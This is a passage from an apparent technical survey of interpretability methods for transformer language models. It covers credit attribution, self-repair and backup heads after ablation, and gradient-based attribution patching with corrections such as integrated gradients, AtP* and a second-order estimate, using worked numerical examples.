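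The safeguard prevents credit from growing without limit when contributions nearly cancel. The divisor D keeps the sign of the sum of the contributions rᵢ, but its size is at least 0.8 × Σ|rᵢ|. Suppose a node divides a credit of 2 between contributions of 6 and −4. Dividing by their sum would give shares of 6 and −4. The safeguard raises the divisor from 2 to 8, so the shares are 1.5 and −1, which add up to only 0.5. UNPACK therefore doesn't conserve credit exactly when contributions largely cancel. Chen and colleagues found on 15 short texts that token scores were no better than chance without the safeguard, while any factor from 0.2 to 2 in place of 0.8 worked.

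### How well UNPACK's scores match interventions

Chen and colleagues first tested a simpler measure of how strongly one node affects a later node's selection of entries. For a later attention head, the measure is the standard deviation, across positions, of what the earlier node adds to the head's attention scores. They used the standard deviation because adding the same constant to every score would not change the softmax. For a later MLP, the measure is the length of the vector that the earlier node adds to the neurons' totals.

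They summed these scores over all later heads or all later MLPs. They then subtracted the node's output from the inputs of those heads or MLPs and measured how much perplexity rose. In five Pythia models with 160 million to 6.9 billion parameters, the average rank correlation within a layer between the summed scores and the rise in perplexity was 0.72 to 0.86 for attention and 0.86 to 0.96 for MLPs.

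These figures are encouraging, but they do not test the backward division of credit, because the scores come from an earlier step. Each layer's rank correlation also covers only about five nodes. Chen and colleagues chose these nodes to cover the range of scores, which makes a high correlation more likely than among nodes with similar scores.

The IOI circuit provides a test of the division itself. Chen and colleagues started the backward calculation from a head in the circuit instead of from the logits and ranked the earlier heads by the credit they received through each branch. They left out layer 0. Over 100 sentences, UNPACK recovered all the connections they checked:

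| Connection from path patching | Branch | Median rank of best head | Share of cases in which one appeared |
|---|---|---|---|
| S-inhibition heads → name movers | Query | 1 | 100 percent |
| Duplicate token heads → S-inhibition heads | Value | 1 | 95 percent |
| Induction heads → S-inhibition heads | Value | 2 | 96 percent |
| Previous token heads → induction heads | Key | 3 | 98 percent |

The branches also matched. In the name movers' key branch, the S-inhibition heads had a median rank of only 10 and appeared in 48 percent of cases.

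The results were less clear for a second circuit, which lets GPT-2 small complete a phrase such as "from the year 1732 to the year 17" with a later year. Earlier work using path patching found six heads that feed the MLP in layer 8. With layer 0 excluded, UNPACK ranked the highest of these heads 2nd among that MLP's inputs and the lowest 31st. UNPACK can thus show that a group of heads matters without identifying every head in it.

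Chen and colleagues tested the credit assigned to input tokens by removing words in order of their credit and measuring how quickly the predicted word became less likely. UNPACK scored 0.085, compared with 0.084 for information flow routes and 0.066 for AttnLRP. Information flow routes don't depend on the predicted word, so a method can do well on this test without explaining why the model chose one word over another.

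### Contribution without causal effect

A node can contribute to the output on every input without contributing to the difference between two outputs. Suppose we add a constant node to the four-node example, so that y = 3a − 4b + 5. The constant contributes 5 at every x, including the original and reference inputs, so patching it doesn't change the output.

When Chen and colleagues included layer 0 in their rankings, its heads moved to the top almost everywhere. To find out why, they compared the IOI sentences with control sentences that, like Wang and colleagues' reference sentences, use three different names, so the model has no repeated name to reject.

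On the control sentences, the circuit's heads in layers 2 to 6 appeared among the expected inputs 30 to 70 percentage points less often. Nodes outside the circuit dropped by at most 19 points. Head 3.0, which detects repeated names, supplied 4.4 percent of the credit entering the S-inhibition heads on IOI sentences but only 0.2 percent on the controls. Results for layer-0 heads hardly changed, and Chen and colleagues conclude that these heads act much like a bias and that high credit on one prompt is not evidence of a causal role in the task.

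A matched control is therefore necessary, but it can also be misleading. Wang and colleagues had included head 0.1 in the IOI circuit as a duplicate token head, yet it accounted for 10.8 percent of the credit on IOI sentences and 14.7 percent on the controls, which makes it look irrelevant to the task. A head can write different information on two prompts while getting a similar amount of credit on both, so similar credit doesn't rule out a causal effect. For some tasks, including the one about years, Chen and colleagues had no suitable control.

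### Why different rules give different scores

A common objection to these methods is that the scores depend on the rules, and no rule is clearly right. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives a simple example. Let y = x₁x₂x₃ with inputs 2, 3 and 4, so y = 24. AttnLRP's half-and-half rule gives different scores depending on which multiplication the network does first.

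| Order of multiplication | x₁ | x₂ | x₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| (x₁x₂)x₃ | 6 | 6 | 12 |
| x₁(x₂x₃) | 12 | 6 | 6 |

You et al. trained an attention network without a softmax, in which the order of the matrix multiplications does not affect the output. The AttnLRP scores for the two orders had a correlation of only 0.79.

One reply is to treat the whole product as a single operation. Achtibat et al. give a rule that divides relevance equally among any number of factors, so each input would get 8. You et al. suggest something similar for whole attention blocks but do not test it. In a standard transformer, the softmax comes between the two multiplications, so their order is fixed and this simple form of the ambiguity cannot arise.

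You et al. judge the rules by leave-one-out scores, which measure how much the output changes when one input is removed. Setting any of the three factors to 0 lowers y by 24, so the leave-one-out scores add up to 72. No method whose scores add up to the output of 24 can match them. When inputs interact, any rule that satisfies completeness will therefore disagree to some extent with interventions.

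The choice of test also affects which rule looks better. On short film reviews classified by BERT, CP-LRP had a correlation of 0.52 with leave-one-out scores, while AttnLRP had 0.22. But when You and colleagues removed words in order of relevance, AttnLRP separated important from unimportant words slightly better (0.83 versus 0.79). On longer reviews, the two had nearly equal correlations, and CP-LRP separated the words better.

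Chen and colleagues respond to the objection by deriving UNPACK from two stated assumptions, so that a score has a definite meaning for anyone who accepts them. This helps, but some choices are still arbitrary. For example, giving each attention branch a third of the credit does not follow from either assumption.

A more practical reply is to choose the rule that best predicts the intervention of interest. A researcher can patch a sample of nodes in the model under study and compare the results with the rule's scores before relying on the scores for the remaining nodes. Such a check would show that RelP only roughly predicts patching results for Qwen2-7B on the IOI task, even though its predictions are almost exact for the MLPs of GPT-2 small.

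## When later nodes compensate for a removed one

Removing an important node sometimes barely changes the output, because later nodes behave differently without it. In the four-node example at x = 2, node a contributes 6 directly to an output of 2, so losing that contribution alone would lower y to −4. But when we set a to 0, b switches off and its −4 disappears, so y falls only from 2 to 0. Researchers call this self-repair. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, define it as:

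self-repair = change in the output − change in the removed node's direct contribution

For node a, this is −2 − (−6) = 4. Someone who measured only the total effect would score node a at 2 and miss most of what it sends to the output.

### The Hydra effect

Wang and colleagues came across self-repair when they removed the name movers from GPT-2 small. In *The Hydra Effect* (2023), McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues looked for it in a 7-billion-parameter model from Google DeepMind's Chinchilla family. They used 1,209 factual prompts, such as ones asking which sport an athlete plays, and tracked the logit of the model's preferred next token. They measured the direct effect of each attention layer and MLP with direct logit attribution, and the total effect by patching in the layer's output from other prompts.

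McGrath and colleagues expected the total effect of removing a layer to be at least as large as its direct effect, since removal should also harm later layers that use its output. For most layers and prompts, the total effect was smaller. To find out why, they remeasured every layer's direct effect after each removal. When they removed attention layer 18, for example, attention layer 20 contributed more than before. Some late MLPs that normally lower the preferred token's logit also lowered it less. In the middle layers, where compensation was strongest, these two responses together restored about 70 percent of the lost logit. The name "Hydra effect" refers to the increased contribution from other attention layers.

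A whole layer is a large piece to remove, and factual prompts are a narrow kind of text, so Rushing and Nanda removed single heads on ordinary text. Their models included GPT-2, several sizes of Pythia and Llama-7B. They replaced each head's output with its output on unrelated text, then looked at the 2 percent of tokens where the head's direct effect was largest. Many heads in the later layers showed self-repair, but the amount varied enormously from token to token. On some tokens, self-repair exceeded the loss, so the model did better without the head. They don't report what share of the loss was repaired overall, because dividing self-repair by the direct effect often produced extreme values.

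### Normalisation

Part of this compensation involves no other head or neuron. Removing a head also changes the divisor of the final normalisation, which grows with the length of the residual stream. If the divisor goes from S to S′ and nothing else responds, the logit changes by:

(S/S′ − 1) × original logit + (S/S′) × change in the head's direct contribution

Suppose the correct token has a logit of 15, the head contributes 0.5 to it, and S/S′ is 1.02. The first term is 0.30 and the second is −0.51, so the logit falls by only 0.21. Normalisation offsets more than half of the loss by scaling up everything that remains.

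The divisor usually shrinks because a head's output tends to point in a similar direction to the rest of the stream, so removing it shortens the stream. For one head in Pythia-160M, Rushing and Nanda found that the divisor shrank on 91 percent of tokens when they replaced the head's output with its output from other text, and on every token when they set the output to zero. On average across many layers, normalisation compensated for around 30 percent of a removed head's direct effect. They treat this figure as rough because they had to cap each token's share between 0 and 100 percent.

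Rescaling should matter less for a logit difference than for a single logit, because it multiplies a smaller number. A 2 percent rescaling changes a logit of 15 by 0.30, but changes a logit difference of 4 by only 0.08. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) later measured the gap between the logits of the two answers to true-or-false questions in four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. Normalisation explained at most 4.5 percent of the compensation checked, which fits this expectation.

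### Nodes that suppress a prediction

Node b compensates for a by subtracting less. The negative name movers in GPT-2 small do the same, as *Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) showed for head 10.7. When earlier layers predict a word that has already appeared in the text, this head attends back to the word and lowers its logit. For instance, after "All's fair in love and", earlier layers predict "love" again, and lowering the logit of "love" makes "war" more likely. When McDougall and colleagues removed everything the head does except this mechanism, it kept 76.9 percent of its effect on the model's predictions.

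On the IOI task, removing the name movers leaves the two negative heads with less of a prediction to suppress. McDougall and colleagues attribute 39 percent of the self-repair that follows to these heads.

Single neurons can also compensate for a removed node. In Llama-7B, Rushing and Nanda removed a head near the end of the network and looked for the neuron in the last MLP that compensated most. In over 40 percent of cases, that neuron alone offset a tenth or more of the head's direct effect. Such neurons are hard to list in advance because they differ from one text to the next.

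### Backup nodes

A backup node contributes little while another node is working and much more once that node is gone. The four-node example has no such node, but we can add one:

- c = max(0, x − a)
- y = 3a − 4b + c

Since a always equals x, c is 0 on every real input and the network behaves exactly as before. If we now set a to 0 at x = 2, y loses the 6 that a contributes directly. But b also drops to 0, which restores 4 because b no longer subtracts from y, and c rises to 2, which restores the other 2, so y is still 2.

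In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) measured this compensation in the eight backup name movers of GPT-2 small. When they removed the three name movers, the backups' direct contribution rose from 0.57 to 1.68, and the logit difference fell only from 2.57 to 2.29. Removing the name movers and backups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their separate effects.

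McDougall and colleagues found that backup heads and negative heads respond to the name movers in opposite ways. When the name movers copy "Mary", negative heads attend to "Mary" more and backup heads attend to it less. Removing the name movers reverses both effects. Negative heads then lower the logit of "Mary" less and backup heads raise it more, so both changes favor the right answer.

### Compensation in larger models

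Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, divided the compensation on the IOI task exactly between these sources:

loss in output = direct contribution removed − suppression released − backup response − normalisation

The backup response is the net change in all the remaining heads and MLPs, so it includes any that got worse. In GPT-2 XL, removing the ten heads that contributed most to retrieving the right name produced 0.97 logits of self-repair. Released suppression accounted for 0.32 of this and the backup response for 0.51, which leaves 0.14 for normalisation.

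Gupta and colleagues then compared six Pythia models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters, all trained on the same data in the same order. They chose removals that took away a similar direct contribution from each model. They also repeated the removals with the main backup heads frozen at their original outputs, and again with the suppressing heads frozen too. The table gives results in logits for the two smallest and two largest models. A negative loss means the model did better after the removal.

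| Model | Direct contribution removed | Loss in output | Loss with backups frozen | Loss with backups and suppressing heads frozen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-410M | 0.80 | −0.07 | 0.08 | 0.73 |
| Pythia-1B | 0.80 | −0.23 | −0.13 | 0.82 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 0.83 | 0.56 | 0.68 | 0.91 |
| Pythia-12B | 0.85 | 0.58 | 0.88 | 1.02 |

The two small models compensated for the entire loss. Released suppression accounted for most of this compensation in Pythia-410M but much less in Pythia-1B, where the other heads' response was larger. The 12-billion-parameter model compensated for about a third of its loss. It had less suppression to release, only 5 percent of its logit difference compared with 25 percent in the smallest model. Freezing its backup heads raised the loss by 0.30 logits, yet the net response of all its remaining heads was only 0.07. Gupta and colleagues suggest that opposing changes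 in other heads cancelled much of the backup heads' contribution, but they have not tested this.

OPT, a second model family, showed the same trend with size. But Pythia-6.9B made up about 32 percent of its loss, while the Chinchilla model of almost the same size made up about 70 percent in its middle layers, so large models do not always compensate little. The two experiments differed in task, in output measure and in whether they removed heads or layers, and any of these could explain the gap.

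### What compensation means

Researchers disagree about why models compensate. One view is that training produces compensation as a safeguard. Wang and colleagues suspected that the cause was dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of the network and so favors networks with backup components. McGrath and colleagues found the Hydra effect in a model that DeepMind had trained without dropout, so dropout can't be a general explanation. They conjecture instead that training updates occasionally break parts of the network, which has a similar effect. Without some such disruption during training, a safeguard would be wasteful, since nobody removes a model's layers in ordinary use.

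Rushing and Nanda suggest that several heads may be able to do the same job, rather than some serving as spares, and that the earliest one to do it may leave a signal that the job is done. In support of this, the backup name movers also copy names on ordinary text with nothing removed. They also copied names when Rushing and Nanda gave them the residual stream that the name movers normally read. But induction heads and previous token heads seem to have no such substitutes, so the idea cannot cover every kind of head.

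Ahmad and colleagues argue that compensation is a by-product of opposition that is always present. In each of their four models, one or two neurons carried more than half of the true-or-false verdict. They changed these neurons' values in steps from those on a true statement to those on a matching false one, or the reverse, and measured how much each of 81 later units contributed to the verdict. Of the 81 units, 68 responded roughly in a straight line from the first step, whereas the contribution of a unit that responded only to a failure would have stayed flat and then risen. Of those 68, 52 moved against the neurons' signal and 16 moved with it.

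This is good evidence against a mechanism that only ablation activates, but it does not rule out backups. Node c contributes nothing while a is intact, yet it also responds linearly as a falls from 2 to 0. Ahmad and colleagues also studied only one task, and they chose units whose weights promote or suppress words about truth and falsity.

A third possibility is that ablation itself creates the effect, by giving later nodes inputs that never occur naturally. The normalisation results show that this happens to some extent, especially when researchers set activations to zero. It can't be the whole explanation, because Ahmad and colleagues saw the response while keeping the main neurons within their natural range. Gupta and colleagues also saw it when, instead of removing heads, they damaged ten of them in Pythia-410M by storing their weights at very low precision. This reduced those heads'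 direct contribution by 1.70 logits, but the output fell by only 0.54.

The by-product account has the most direct support, because the suppression released when a node is removed can be measured and is often large. Nobody has yet shown that training selects for compensation itself.

### Testing for compensation

The simplest check is to measure a node's direct and total effects on the same inputs and compare them.

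| Direct effect | Total effect | Likely meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Large | About the same | Later nodes respond little, or their responses cancel |
| Large | Much smaller | Later nodes compensate, and the node matters in the intact network |
| Small | Large | The node works through later nodes, as the S-inhibition heads do |
| Small | Small | The node is irrelevant, or it is a backup for another node |

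If the total effect is much smaller, the next step is to remove the node again while freezing the later nodes at their original values, separately and together. Removing a suspected compensator, both alone and along with the first node, then shows what kind of node it is. In the extended example at x = 2, where y is normally 2, the results are:

| Intervention | y | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Remove a | 2 | 0 |
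| Remove a, freeze b | −2 | −4 |
| Remove a, freeze c | 0 | −2 |
| Remove a, freeze b and c | −4 | −6 |
| Remove b | 6 | +4 |
| Remove a and b | 2 | 0 |
| Remove c | 2 | 0 |
| Remove a and c | 0 | −2 |

Freezing both b and c recovers the direct effect of 6, so together they account for all of the compensation. Removing b raises the output when a is present but has no effect once a is removed, so b is a suppressing node. Removing c has no effect when a is present but lowers the output by 2 once a is removed, so c is a backup.

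In a real transformer, the final normalisation is one of the components to freeze. If freezing only the normalisation brings the total effect close to the direct effect, the gap can be explained without any head or neuron compensating. If a gap remains after freezing every component suspected of compensating, other nodes are responding as well. Freezing heads can also make the loss larger than the direct contribution removed, as in Pythia-12B, because the frozen heads' outputs also affect later nodes.

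Gong and colleagues used the removal test to search for backups. They measured the effect of removing each head, first from the intact model and then from the model without its name movers, and ranked heads by how much the effect grew. A randomly chosen backup name mover ranked above a randomly chosen other head 94 percent of the time, compared with 67 percent for the best score they computed on the intact model alone. With normalisation frozen, the figure rose to 98 percent. It fell to about 40 percent when they instead removed other sets of three heads that did similar damage, so the ranking depends on which heads are missing and not just on how much damage their removal does.

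The method is less reliable when nobody has already identified the backups. In 12 tests on four groups of heads, Gong and colleagues compared their ranking with how much each head's response protected the output. Agreement was positive in 11 tests but averaged only 0.12, where 1 is perfect. The search also requires the researcher to know which nodes to remove first.

A rough estimate of each node's importance is enough for many purposes. Rushing and Nanda point out that a few nodes usually matter far more than the rest, so partial compensation rarely hides the most important ones. It is more likely to cause errors with borderline nodes, which a researcher may wrongly include or leave out.

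## Estimating the effects with gradients, and correcting the estimates

Attribution patching roughly estimates the importance of every node without patching each one separately. One backward pass computes the gradient of the output with respect to every node. In *Attribution Patching*, Nanda proposed multiplying each gradient by the change that a patch would make to the node. This estimates the effects of all the patches from the same three passes through the network.

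### Attribution patching

Let M(n) be the output measure as a function of one node's activation n, with all later nodes free to respond. The node has the value o on the original input and r on the reference input. Taylor's theorem lets us approximate a smooth function near a point by a straight line with the same slope. Starting from the original run, this gives:

M(r) ≈ M(o) + (r − o) · g

Here g is the gradient of M with respect to n on the original input. Rearranging gives the attribution patching score:

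M(o) − M(r) ≈ (o − r) · g

The left side is the total effect that activation patching would measure by noising. If we take the gradient on the reference input instead, the same score estimates the effect of denoising.

The method needs a forward pass on each of the two inputs and one backward pass. Each score then takes only a multiplication and a sum. Nanda counts a backward pass as two forward passes, so the calculation takes about as much compute as four forward passes. Patching each of GPT-2 XL's 1,200 heads at every position of a 100-token prompt would take 120,000 forward passes, or about 30,000 times as much compute.

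Because the formula is linear, a layer's score is the sum of its heads' scores, and a head's score is the sum of its scores at each position. Scores from different layers overlap, as total effects do, so they don't add up in this way.

### Edge attribution patching

Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, applied the same estimate to edges and called it edge attribution patching, or EAP. For an edge from node u to node v, the score is:

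(u on the original input − u on the reference input) · (gradient with respect to the input of v)

One backward pass is enough to estimate the effects of all edges because the input to a node v is a sum of the outputs of earlier nodes. Adding a small amount to any term of that sum changes the input by the same amount, so every edge into v shares one gradient. An attention head has three such inputs, for its queries, keys and values.

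EAP needs 400 forward passes and 200 backward passes to estimate the effect of every edge between GPT-2 small's heads on 200 pairs of sentences, whereas patching each edge would need 5.7 million runs. In *When Attribution Patching Lies*, Zhang and Wang (2026) scored a GPT-2 small graph of 32,491 edges on 100 examples in 1.6 seconds on one graphics card.

EAP fails completely when the output measure is the KL divergence from the original prediction, which is a common choice. This divergence is at its minimum on the original run, so every gradient there is 0. Syed and colleagues avoided this by using measures such as the logit difference.

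### Where a straight line goes wrong

In the four-node example, y rises by 3 for each unit of a until a reaches 1, then falls by 1 for each further unit. A single gradient gives only one of these slopes. The table compares the scores with the exact effects for x = 2 against x = 0.

| | Exact effect | Gradient at x = 2 | Gradient at x = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edge a → y | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Edge a → b | −4 | −8 | 0 |
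| Node a | 2 | −2 | 6 |

At x = 2, node b is on, and the gradient estimate is computed as if b stayed on all the way down to 0. This doubles the effect through b and gives a's score the wrong sign. At x = 0, b is off, so the gradient omits the path through b and gives a score of 6. The direct edge has no threshold, so both gradients give its effect correctly.

Errors like these are common in real models. Syed and colleagues compared EAP with exact patching in a small transformer that completes Python documentation. The estimates explained only 27 percent of the variation in the exact effects and were on average about twice as large. For the worst edges, they changed the activation gradually and found that the effect levelled off instead of growing in a straight line. All of these edges started at the embeddings, and a mixture of two words' embeddings is an unusual input for any later node.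 EAP's ranking of edges was still useful enough to recover circuits that researchers had found by hand better than ACDC did on two of three tasks. ACDC is an automated search that patches one edge at a time.

On the IOI task in GPT-2 small, Nanda found that the estimates were good for head outputs, queries, keys and values, but poor for the residual stream and the first MLP. A linear estimate works well for small changes, and because of normalisation, a change's size has to be judged relative to the whole residual stream. Replacing the entire stream is never a small change. The first MLP's output makes up much of the early stream, and later layers seem to use it as part of the token's embedding.

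### Integrated gradients

Integrated gradients, which Sundararajan, Taly and Yan introduced in 2017, measures the slope along the whole way from reference to original. Let the inputs move together in a straight line from their reference values rᵢ to their original values oᵢ. At each point, the output changes at a rate equal to the sum of (oᵢ − rᵢ) × gᵢ, where gᵢ is the gradient at that point. Adding up these changes over the whole line gives the total change:

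M(o) − M(r) = Σᵢ (oᵢ − rᵢ) × (average of gᵢ along the line)

Each term is the score of one input. Because the equation is exact, the scores add up to the difference between the two outputs, a property called completeness.

In the four-node example, the slope is 3 for the first half of the line and −1 for the second. The average is 1, so the score is 2 × 1 = 2, which is correct. The method also handles products. If the output is u × v and both factors go from 0 to 1, the gradient at the original input gives each factor a score of 1, and the gradient at the reference gives each 0. The average slope along the line is ½, so each factor gets ½. This is the same division Kawakami and Tian reach by moving in tiny steps.

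In practice, a computer averages the slope at a limited number of points. *Investigating the Indirect Object Identification circuit in Mamba* (2024) describes 5 to 10 points as usually enough. Functions with sharp bends need more points. In the four-node example, five evenly spaced points starting from x = 0 have slopes of 3, 3, 3, −1 and −1, which gives a score of 2.8 instead of 2.

### Integrating over inputs or over activations

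EAP-IG, which Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov proposed in 2024, replaces the single gradient in the EAP score with the average of gradients taken at several points. The researcher has to choose which quantity to vary between points.

The usual version blends the input embeddings of the two prompts in different proportions, runs the network on each blend and averages the gradient at each node's input. Ten blends need ten forward and ten backward passes, however many edges there are. But the scores of hidden nodes can still be wrong, because their values don't change evenly when the input does. Suppose the output were b² instead of y. As x goes from 0 to 2, b stays at 0 for half of the way, where the slope of b² is also 0. The average slope is ½, so b gets a score of ½ although its real effect is 1.

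Moving b itself evenly from 0 to 1 gives an average slope of 1 and the right score. If everything else keeps its original value and there are enough points, integrating over one node's activation always gives that node's exact patching effect. However, each node needs its own set of passes. Llama 3.1 8B has 1,024 heads, so ten points per head take 10,240 backward passes per prompt. Zhang and Wang estimate that this would take about 25 days on one graphics card for each task.

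Moving all the activations together would again take little compute, but the scores would then include interactions between activations. If u and v both go from 1 to 0 in the product u × v, patching either one alone lowers the output by 1, while integrating as both move together attributes a drop of ½ to each. Integrating over inputs is therefore the practical choice for scoring a whole graph, and integrating over single activations is better for checking a short list.

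### Errors from attention

Attention often produces false negatives, in which an important node gets a score near 0. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) identified two causes and proposed a fix for each, and they call the corrected method AtP*.

One cause of error is saturation. Suppose an attention head gives two positions scores of 8 and 0. The first position then gets 0.9997 of the attention, and the softmax is nearly flat at this point. If a patch lowers the first score to −8, that position's attention weight falls to 0.0003, but the gradient predicts a fall of only 0.005. AtP* avoids this by recomputing the softmax exactly for a patched query or key and using the gradient only for the steps after it.

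The other cause is cancellation. Suppose the weight from b to y were −3 instead of −4. At x = 2, the two slopes of 3 and −3 would cancel, so a would score 0 although its real effect would be 3. AtP* repeats the backward pass several times, each time blocking the gradient through one layer, and averages the absolute scores. With b blocked, a scores 6, so it stays on the list of candidates. This method needs one extra backward pass per layer and loses the score's sign.

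Kramár and colleagues recommend AtP* for choosing which nodes to patch and give a method for bounding the probability that important nodes remain undetected.

GIM, which Edin and colleagues proposed in 2025, corrects for how softmax redistributes attention. Suppose a head gives half of its attention to each of two positions, and both have a value of 1. Lowering one position's score moves attention to the other, so the output stays at 1. Both scores therefore have a gradient of 0, even though the head depends on the two positions together. GIM changes the backward pass so that redistribution doesn't hide the effect of nodes like these scores.

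But a real patch to either score would also leave the output at 1, so the gradient of 0 correctly estimates the effect of a single patch. GIM is useful for finding sets of nodes that work together, which may explain its mixed results in Zhang and Wang's tests. For the five heads with the largest effects, GIM was less accurate than plain attribution patching in 12 of 13 comparisons. In a separate test over the heads of Pythia-410M, GIM reduced the error from 4.4 to 2.6 percent, slightly better than the 2.9 percent for AtP*. Zhang and Wang wrote their own version of AtP* because there was no official code.

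### The second-order correction

Zhang and Wang looked for a general account of the error. Let a be a node's activation, δ the change that a patch makes to it and g the gradient at a. Taylor's theorem gives the next term after the straight line:

real effect = g · δ + ½ δᵀHδ + remainder

H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the output with respect to a, and it describes how the slope varies with the activation. For a node with a single value, the term is half the second derivative times δ². The correction adds this term to the estimate.

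Suppose the output is a³ and a patch changes a from 1 to 2, so the real effect is 8 − 1 = 7. The slope at a = 1 is 3, which gives an estimate of 3 × 1 = 3. The second derivative at a = 1 is 6, so the correction is ½ × 6 × 1² = 3. The corrected estimate is 6, which leaves an error of 1.

A real model's Hessian is far too large to write out, but a researcher needs only its product with δ. To compute this product, the researcher computes the gradient, takes its dot product with δ and differentiates the result. Including the forward pass, this takes about three times as long as plain attribution patching.

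For large patches, Zhang and Wang divide δ into K equal steps and apply the corrected formula from each step's starting point. In the example, two steps give 2.25 and 4.5, for a total of 6.75. The error falls from 1 to 0.25, consistent with their proof that the error's upper bound shrinks in proportion to 1/K².

The size of the correction relative to the estimate also provides a warning, which they call the reliability score:

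reliability score = |δᵀHδ| / (2 × |g · δ|)

A score near 0 suggests the estimate is good, while a score near 1 means the error could be as large as the estimate. In the a³ example, the score is 3/3 = 1.

### Why the correction fails at a ReLU

In the four-node example, neither the correction nor the warning works. On each side of a = 1, y is a straight line in a, so its second derivative is 0. The slope changes only at a = 1, where the second derivative doesn't exist. At a = 2, the correction and the reliability score are therefore both 0, and a score of 0 means the estimate is perfectly reliable, even though it has the wrong sign.

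Zhang and Wang's proof requires a smooth function, so it doesn't cover this case. They point out that the activation functions in the models they tested, such as GELU and SiLU, are smooth. The multi-step version helps with a ReLU because some of its steps start on the other side of the bend. With five equal steps from a = 2 to 0, the slopes at the start of each step are −1, −1, −1, 3 and 3, so the estimate is −1.2, while the real effect is −2. Since every second-order term is 0, this is the same as integrated gradients with five points.

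### Curvature in the rest of the network

Zhang and Wang tried correcting the estimate for a patched neuron with the second derivative of the neuron's own activation function, which is easy to calculate. The resulting error was over 750 percent, far worse than with no correction. Across three model families, the curvature of the whole network was 2 to 66 times the neuron's own curvature, and the correlation between the two was only 0.04.

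The four-node example has the same structure. Node a copies x, so it has no curvature, and the error in its score comes entirely from the threshold in b. Zhang and Wang argue that AtP* and GIM are therefore incomplete, since they repair only local steps. This criticism is fair for the changes to the softmax, but less fair for the repeated backward passes in AtP*, which do account for later layers.

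### How much the correction improves the estimates

Zhang and Wang tested models with 124 million to 9 billion parameters on the IOI task, factual questions and sentences about years. They measured the average error on the five heads with the largest real effects, as a percentage of the range of real effects. The table gives some of the results.

| Model and task | Attribution patching | One-step correction | Five-step correction | Integrated gradients, 10 points per head |
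|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, IOI | 18.1 | 12.0 | 3.0 | 3.3 |
| Pythia-410M, IOI | 22.3 | 47.5 | 18.0 | 17.3 |
| Gemma-2-2B, facts | 51.7 | 43.2 | 40.7 | 40.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, IOI | 19.8 | 8.4 | 3.5 | Not run |
| Llama 3.1 8B, facts | 53.2 | 50.5 | 48.7 | Not run |

The five-step correction removed 82 percent of the error for Llama on the IOI task, but only 8 percent on factual questions. The factual prompts differed by a random word, which is a larger disturbance than swapping two names. Integrated gradients should approach the exact effect as the number of points grows, so ten points were probably too few for these prompts, where its error was 40.6 percent. In Pythia-410M, the one-step correction overshot and doubled the error, because the patches were too large for a second-order formula.

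The one-step correction worked better for typical heads than for the five most important. Across all heads, it reduced the median error by 72 to 90 percent. For neurons patched before their activation function, it removed 56 to 67 percent of the error. For neurons patched after the activation function, the estimates were already good and the correction barely changed them.

When finding circuits, the correction mostly helps with components near the cutoff for inclusion. In GPT-2 small, head 4.11 of the IOI circuit has the seventh-largest real effect, 0.765, but attribution patching estimated it at 0.174 and ranked it 27th. The correction raised the estimate to 0.404 and the rank to 12th, but hardly changed the overall ranking of heads.

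### The cost compared with integrated gradients

Zhang and Wang count two backward passes per head for each step of the correction and one for each point of integrated gradients. At ten passes per head, the two methods tied on seven of nine tasks, and the correction did better on the other two. Zhang and Wang also report that on Pythia-410M the correction had a lower error than integrated gradients with less than a third of the passes (18.0 percent with 10 passes, against 18.5 percent with 35). This advantage is doubtful, because integrated gradients with only 10 passes had an error of 17.3 percent.

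The correction's main advantage is in larger models. For models of 8 billion parameters or more, the one-step version took between 2.4 and 28.7 hours on a graphics card, compared with an estimated 25 days for integrated gradients. EAP-IG over inputs is also fast at this size, but it doesn't measure each head's isolated effect.

Zhang and Wang also describe computing the corrections for all heads together, with two backward passes per prompt. This takes much less computation, but the result includes interactions between heads. For example, if u and v both fall from 1 to 0 in u × v, the gradient gives the exact effect of patching either one alone, which is −1. The joint correction would add ½ to each estimate, making both wrong.

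### Learning the errors from a few exact patches

*Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (Zhang, Zheng and Wang, 2026) introduces a different approach called Guided-AP. Each exact patch measures a node's real effect, and therefore the error in its estimate. If the errors follow a pattern, Guided-AP can use a few of them to correct the estimates for unpatched nodes.

On a single prompt, the errors of many nodes tend to have the same sign. Guided-AP has four steps:

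1. Estimate every node with attribution patching.
2. Exactly patch a small sample of nodes, spread evenly from the smallest estimates to the largest.
3. Add the sample's median error to the estimates of all unpatched nodes.
4. Spend the rest of the budget on exactly patching the nodes with the largest estimates.

For example, if exact patches showed errors of 0.01, 0.02 and 0.30, every remaining estimate would go up by the median, 0.02, so the one large error would not distort them.

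In Gemma-2-9B, which has 14,336 neurons per layer, Guided-AP with 256 exact patches per layer had a 17 to 26 percent lower error than a method that spent the same time patching only the nodes with the largest estimates. In Qwen3-32B, the error was 14 to 18 percent lower. The correction needs a representative sample. When the median error came from the nodes with the largest estimates instead, the correction made the estimates worse in eight of nine settings. Both methods found nearly all of the ten most important neurons, so Guided-AP mainly improves the estimates of the many smaller effects.

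Whether Guided-AP saves time depends on the task. On the IOI task, Guided-AP took 2.1 seconds per layer to bring the error in Gemma-2-9B below 1 percent, while patching the largest estimates alone took 16.4 seconds. On a grammar task, patching alone was faster, and on factual questions Guided-AP did not reach the target.

The error in a node's estimated effect also tends to recur from one prompt to the next, so a researcher can measure it on some prompts and use it to correct the node's average estimate on others. On factual questions, this correction reduced the error of the averages by 75 to 79 percent in two Qwen models. On the IOI task, it raised the error in Qwen2.5-7B by 52 percent, probably because the researchers had patched nodes mainly on prompts where the nodes' estimated effects were large, and the errors on those prompts were not representative of the errors on other prompts.

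Zhang, Zheng and Wang also report lower errors for Guided-AP than for the second-order correction or integrated gradients on Gemma-2-9B, at the settings they tested. Two of the three researchers had previously developed the second-order correction, so independent tests of it or Guided-AP would be valuable.

### A practical workflow

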